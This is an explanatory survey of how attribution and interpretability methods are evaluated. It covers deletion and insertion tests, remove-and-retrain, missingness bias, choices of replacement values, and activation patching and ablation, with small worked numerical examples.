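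Deletion and insertion tests use the same operation to judge an attribution map, which gives every pixel an importance score. A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, often 1% of the image at a time. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Let $f_y$ be the probability of the predicted class and $Q$ a list of fractions of the image. The scores are

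$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} f_y\big(x^{\text{top } q}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} f_y\big(x^{\text{bottom } q}\big),$$

where $x^{\text{top } q}$ is the image with its highest-ranked fraction $q$ replaced and $x^{\text{bottom } q}$ the image with its lowest-ranked fraction replaced. According to *Learn to Rank* (2026), a good map should make the probability fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion.

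The probability may fall because the replaced pixels contained information the network uses, or because the black patch in the photograph itself disrupts the network's prediction.

### Retraining on masked images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the remove-and-retrain benchmark (ROAR), the best-known attempt to separate the two causes. Sara Hooker is a different person from Giles Hooker, who proposed the extrapolation score and wrote with Mentch. Her team replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained new networks on the altered training images. Masked test images are no longer unfamiliar to these networks, so a fall in accuracy should mean that information is missing.

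ResNet-50, a standard image network, correctly classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images, but only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels were replaced at random. Networks trained on such masked images reached 63.53%. At most 13 of the 76 points lost were therefore due to missing information, and the rest to the unfamiliar input.

The benchmark also changed the assessment of several attribution methods. Three common gradient-based methods seemed to find important pixels when the model was not retrained, but after retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did much better.

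The main objection to ROAR, as to refitting models on tabular data, is that it tests a new model. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the benchmark indicates which features are important in the dataset more than which ones a particular network uses. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

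Sara Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data shows that the two questions can have different answers. The data have 16 features, four of which carry information about the class, and a shared disturbance affects all 16. Deleting the 12 uninformative features first made the original linear model's accuracy fall quickly, but a retrained model lost no accuracy until the informative features were being deleted. They conclude that, without retraining, the worst possible ranking wrongly passes the test.

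A version with three features suggests a different reading. Let the class be the sign of $z$, and let

$$x_1 = z/10 + \eta, \qquad x_2 = x_3 = \eta,$$

where $z$ and the disturbance $\eta$ are independent standard normals. The model $x_1 - (x_2+x_3)/2$ equals $z/10$ and is always right. If an analyst sets $x_2$ to its average, 0, the output becomes $z/10 + \eta/2$, which has the correct sign only 56% of the time. A retrained model can use $x_1 - x_3$ and is always right again. Retraining correctly shows that $x_2$ is dispensable, but the fall to 56% is also a correct description of the first model, which needs $x_2$ to subtract the disturbance.

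### The shape of the hole

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed random parts of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed half of each image as scattered pixels, but 28.2% when they removed half as a single rectangle. This is probably because neighbouring pixels reveal most of what a missing pixel contained, but little of what was in the middle of a large block.

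Blurring an attribution map makes the selected regions more compact but can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple filter did so in 74. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share datasets and networks, but the pattern is strong. The same effect may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels.

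Song and colleagues also give a small example in which a worse explanation gets a better score. An outcome equals the first of two coin flips. Half of the models use the first coin and half use the second, and an accurate map highlights the coin that the model uses. Deleting the highlighted coin and retraining leaves an average accuracy of 75%. A map that always highlights the first coin lowers this to 50%, which counts as better even though the map does not depend on the model.

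A later variant, ROAD, fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole's outline harder to see. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses ROAD for this reason. However, Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with the other, at least as often as it improved ROAR scores.

### Training on text with gaps

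Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the idea that the cause is ambiguous when a model's output falls after words are replaced. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the words caused the change in the prediction, and that asking what would have happened if the input had been familiar means asking about a different model. Their argument resembles the defence of marginal Shapley values, but they reach the opposite conclusion about using unfamiliar inputs.

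Suppose that someone trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation compares the model's prediction for the word with its prediction for the mask, which never appeared in the sentiment data. The prediction for the mask depends on the random starting weights and the training settings, although readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

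The proposed remedy is to train on masked text from the start. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. If the developer deploys this model, the objection to ROAR doesn't apply, because the explained model is the one in use. The objection still applies if the model trained on masked text is used only to explain another that is already deployed.

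Masked training also changed the scores for explanations. Sufficiency, one such score, is the confidence a model loses when it is given only the selected words. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search found selections that left an ordinary model 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. For the model with masked training, the best selections left it 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's better score to how easily unfamiliar inputs push its confidence to an extreme.

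They also compared five ways of removing words from ordinary models' inputs. Accuracy fell least when they used a mask token or blocked the network's attention to the removed words. When they filled the gaps with plausible words and averaged the predictions, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method. They treat low accuracy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but accuracy can also fall because the plausible words change what the sentence means. For example, if a generator replaces "not" with "very", the text is realistic but the original label is wrong.

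### Mazes and crossword puzzles

A network's errors on masked images can follow a pattern. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These labels fit a grid of black squares but were unrelated to what remained of the photographs. Predictions often changed even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

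LIME's explanations of the ResNet depended heavily on the colour used to fill the missing patches. Across eight fill colours, the most important patches under one colour agreed with those under another almost as little as random choices would. In a further test, the top patches were removed according to four explanations, which were the network's own, one from the same architecture with a different random seed, one from another architecture, and a random one. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate.

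A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patch tokens, each labelled with its position, so an analyst can drop some patches without replacing them. With patches dropped, the transformer mostly kept its original predictions or chose related classes, and its own LIME explanations now did better than the other three. These explanations also no longer depended on a fill colour, because none was used. Training a ResNet with half of the patches removed reduced its bias considerably, while the transformer hardly needed such training.

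Some researchers still rely on dropping tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong and transformers get right. But an incomplete set of tokens is unusual for a transformer trained on whole images, so its robustness is an experimental finding and does not follow from its design. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found that built-in support for missing values made missingness bias worse in boosted trees on two tabular medical datasets.

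Their own remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs. If $z$ is the list of class scores for a masked input, the corrected scores are

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the complete input. With two classes, this requires fitting six numbers. Fitting a separate correction for each share of masked features works better than using one correction for all shares. They measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the network predicts each class on masked inputs and how often it does so on complete ones. If the network classifies half of the complete scans but 90% of the masked ones as "healthy", the bias is 0.37.

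The correction reduced this number on images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did, although retraining was better for brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the output. The measure only weakly supports this general claim, because it compares only the overall share of each class. A model that assigned masked scans to classes at random, in the right proportions, would have no bias by this measure. Better evidence is that accuracy on masked inputs also rose, and that LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans improved on the sufficiency score. However, these explanations describe the corrected model rather than the original.

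### Realistic replacements

Recent work has concentrated on what should replace deleted pixels. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that, in deletion tests, zeros create unnatural black patches and blurring still changes the data distribution. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with a range of replacements, including single colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it.

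Extrapolation isn't the only reason that perturbation methods can disagree about which feature is more important, because they can also disagree on a linear model. Suppose the model is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 5). Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so $x_1$ seems more important. Both results are correct. They differ because the effect of setting a feature to zero depends on its value as well as its coefficient, while the effect of adding noise depends only on the coefficient.

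The insertion test gave much more stable rankings, but for a worrying reason. Methods that bring the network back to familiar inputs fastest do well whatever replacement is used. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score came from images far from the data, measured by distance to the nearest real image in the network's internal representation. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from images still fairly close to the data.

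In their comparison, the replacements that removed the most information, as measured by the fall in the network's class scores, also moved images furthest from the data. Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with realistic content, didn't solve the problem, because realistic content can be evidence for a class, including the original one. If a dog's head is masked and the inpainting model paints it back in based on the body, the prediction hardly changes and the head appears unimportant.

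Picard and colleagues propose a replacement optimised for each network so that the activations in its second-to-last layer are close to zero. This improved the trade-off, but the network calculates its final class scores from that layer, so the optimisation directly targets one of the two measures they use to judge the replacement.

Sometimes the data include a natural replacement for deleted pixels. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies networks that recognise AI-generated images, and fills each deleted region with the same region of a paired source image. Inpainting with a diffusion model would be useless here, since it would add the traces that the network detects. Filling regions this way requires paired images, which most datasets don't have.

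Very large images cause a separate problem. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of an image, so the first 1% step of an ordinary deletion test can remove a hundred times as many pixels as the evidence contains. Smaller first steps would help with this, but filling the removed area with realistic pixels would not.

### High scores from a black image

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) show how far an insertion score can depart from the network's normal reasoning. They searched directly for the attribution map with the highest insertion score. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the resulting maps were fragmented and noisy but scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of 11 existing methods. When the search started from an entirely black image, it produced patterns that the image networks assigned to the requested class in at least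 92.8% of cases.

For each original image, they then switched off channels (internal feature detectors) one after another until the class probability had halved, which identified a set of channels that supported the prediction. With these channels off, the optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score on the ResNet-50, compared with 38% to 46% for the other methods. The optimised maps' high scores therefore came largely through parts of the network that the original prediction didn't depend on.

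A second version of the search blocks updates that would move internal values further from those for the original image. Its insertion score was 0.590, still above the existing methods, and it produced the requested class from a black image in only 0.1% of cases. This is good evidence that the highest-scoring explanation isn't necessarily the most faithful. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that the channel test also has a weakness, since setting channels to zero can put the network in an unnatural internal state.

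### Zero, mean and borrowed activations

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent, often by changing some of them and observing the effect on the output. Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with its value from a run of the network on another input.

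Suppose two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are always equal, at either 4 or 6, and a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0, h_1 - h_2)$. This unit outputs 0 for every real input. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes $h_2$.

| Edit to $h_2$ | State $(h_1, h_2)$ | Next unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 6) | 0 |
| Zero | (6, 0) | 6 |
| Mean | (6, 5) | 1 |
| Value from another input | (6, 4) | 2 |

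$h_2$ never takes the value zero or its mean. The borrowed value is one it does take, but never when $h_1 = 6$, which is the same problem as with a shuffled column. Copying the whole layer from the other input would avoid the mismatch, but the network would then continue as it does for that input, and the researcher would learn nothing about single activations.

Mean ablation can also add evidence instead of removing it. When Zhang and McMillan tried it in their channel test, some maps scored higher with the supporting channels ablated than with them intact, so they used zeros instead of means.

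Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching single activations will produce unnatural states for almost any shape of data. If the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at $1.41r$ from the centre. The only exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each activation can take any value in its range regardless of the others.

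They also measured the departure for three methods on real networks:

- Adding the average difference between two groups of activations.
- Replacing activations with the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes them as a combination of a few features.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new coordinates in which one part of the activations represents a chosen variable, then swaps that part between inputs.

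With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their findings wrong.

### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure is harmless to a claim about the output if the rest of the network ignores it. If the next layer multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $W$ and the edit adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then

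$$W(h+v) = Wh,$$

and nothing changes afterwards. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 2 to 7 makes no difference, even if 7 never occurs alongside the other activations. The same edit could still mislead a researcher who is studying the individual terms inside the multiplication.

To show a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network with four activations and three hidden units:

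$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\quad u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2-0.5),\quad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The network predicts class A if the units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states. The edit adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the average state of A minus the average state of B, to each state of B.

| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
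| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The edit changes the network's prediction from B to A for both states. In the first case, the prediction changes only because of $u_3$, which is inactive for every natural state. A researcher who saw the prediction change might therefore wrongly conclude that the edit adds what the network normally uses to recognise A. When Grant and colleagues move the edited states to the nearest point in the convex hull of A, the effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused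 it.

The last row of the table weakens that confirmation. For both edited states, the nearest point in the hull is the average of A, which the network doesn't classify as A. This average lies between two separate natural states and never occurs naturally, like the centre of the ring in earlier sections. The activation of $u_3$ is better evidence of a problem than the projection, though it is not unusual in the second edited state.

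An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, an additional input $v_4$ can produce a third class, C. Natural A and B states give C only if $v_4$ is above 1.25, but for the first edited state 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the edit only with small values of $v_4$ would miss the difference.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train DAS with a penalty on the distance between each edited state and the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to the natural ones without reducing the swaps' accuracy. In a simulated task, swaps learned on one group of classes worked worse on another group when the edited states were further from the natural ones, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation. This result is the most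 direct sign that the departures matter in practice, but it comes from small networks on artificial data. The penalty doesn't guarantee that silent units stay silent, and its target is again an average, which may be a state the network never reaches.
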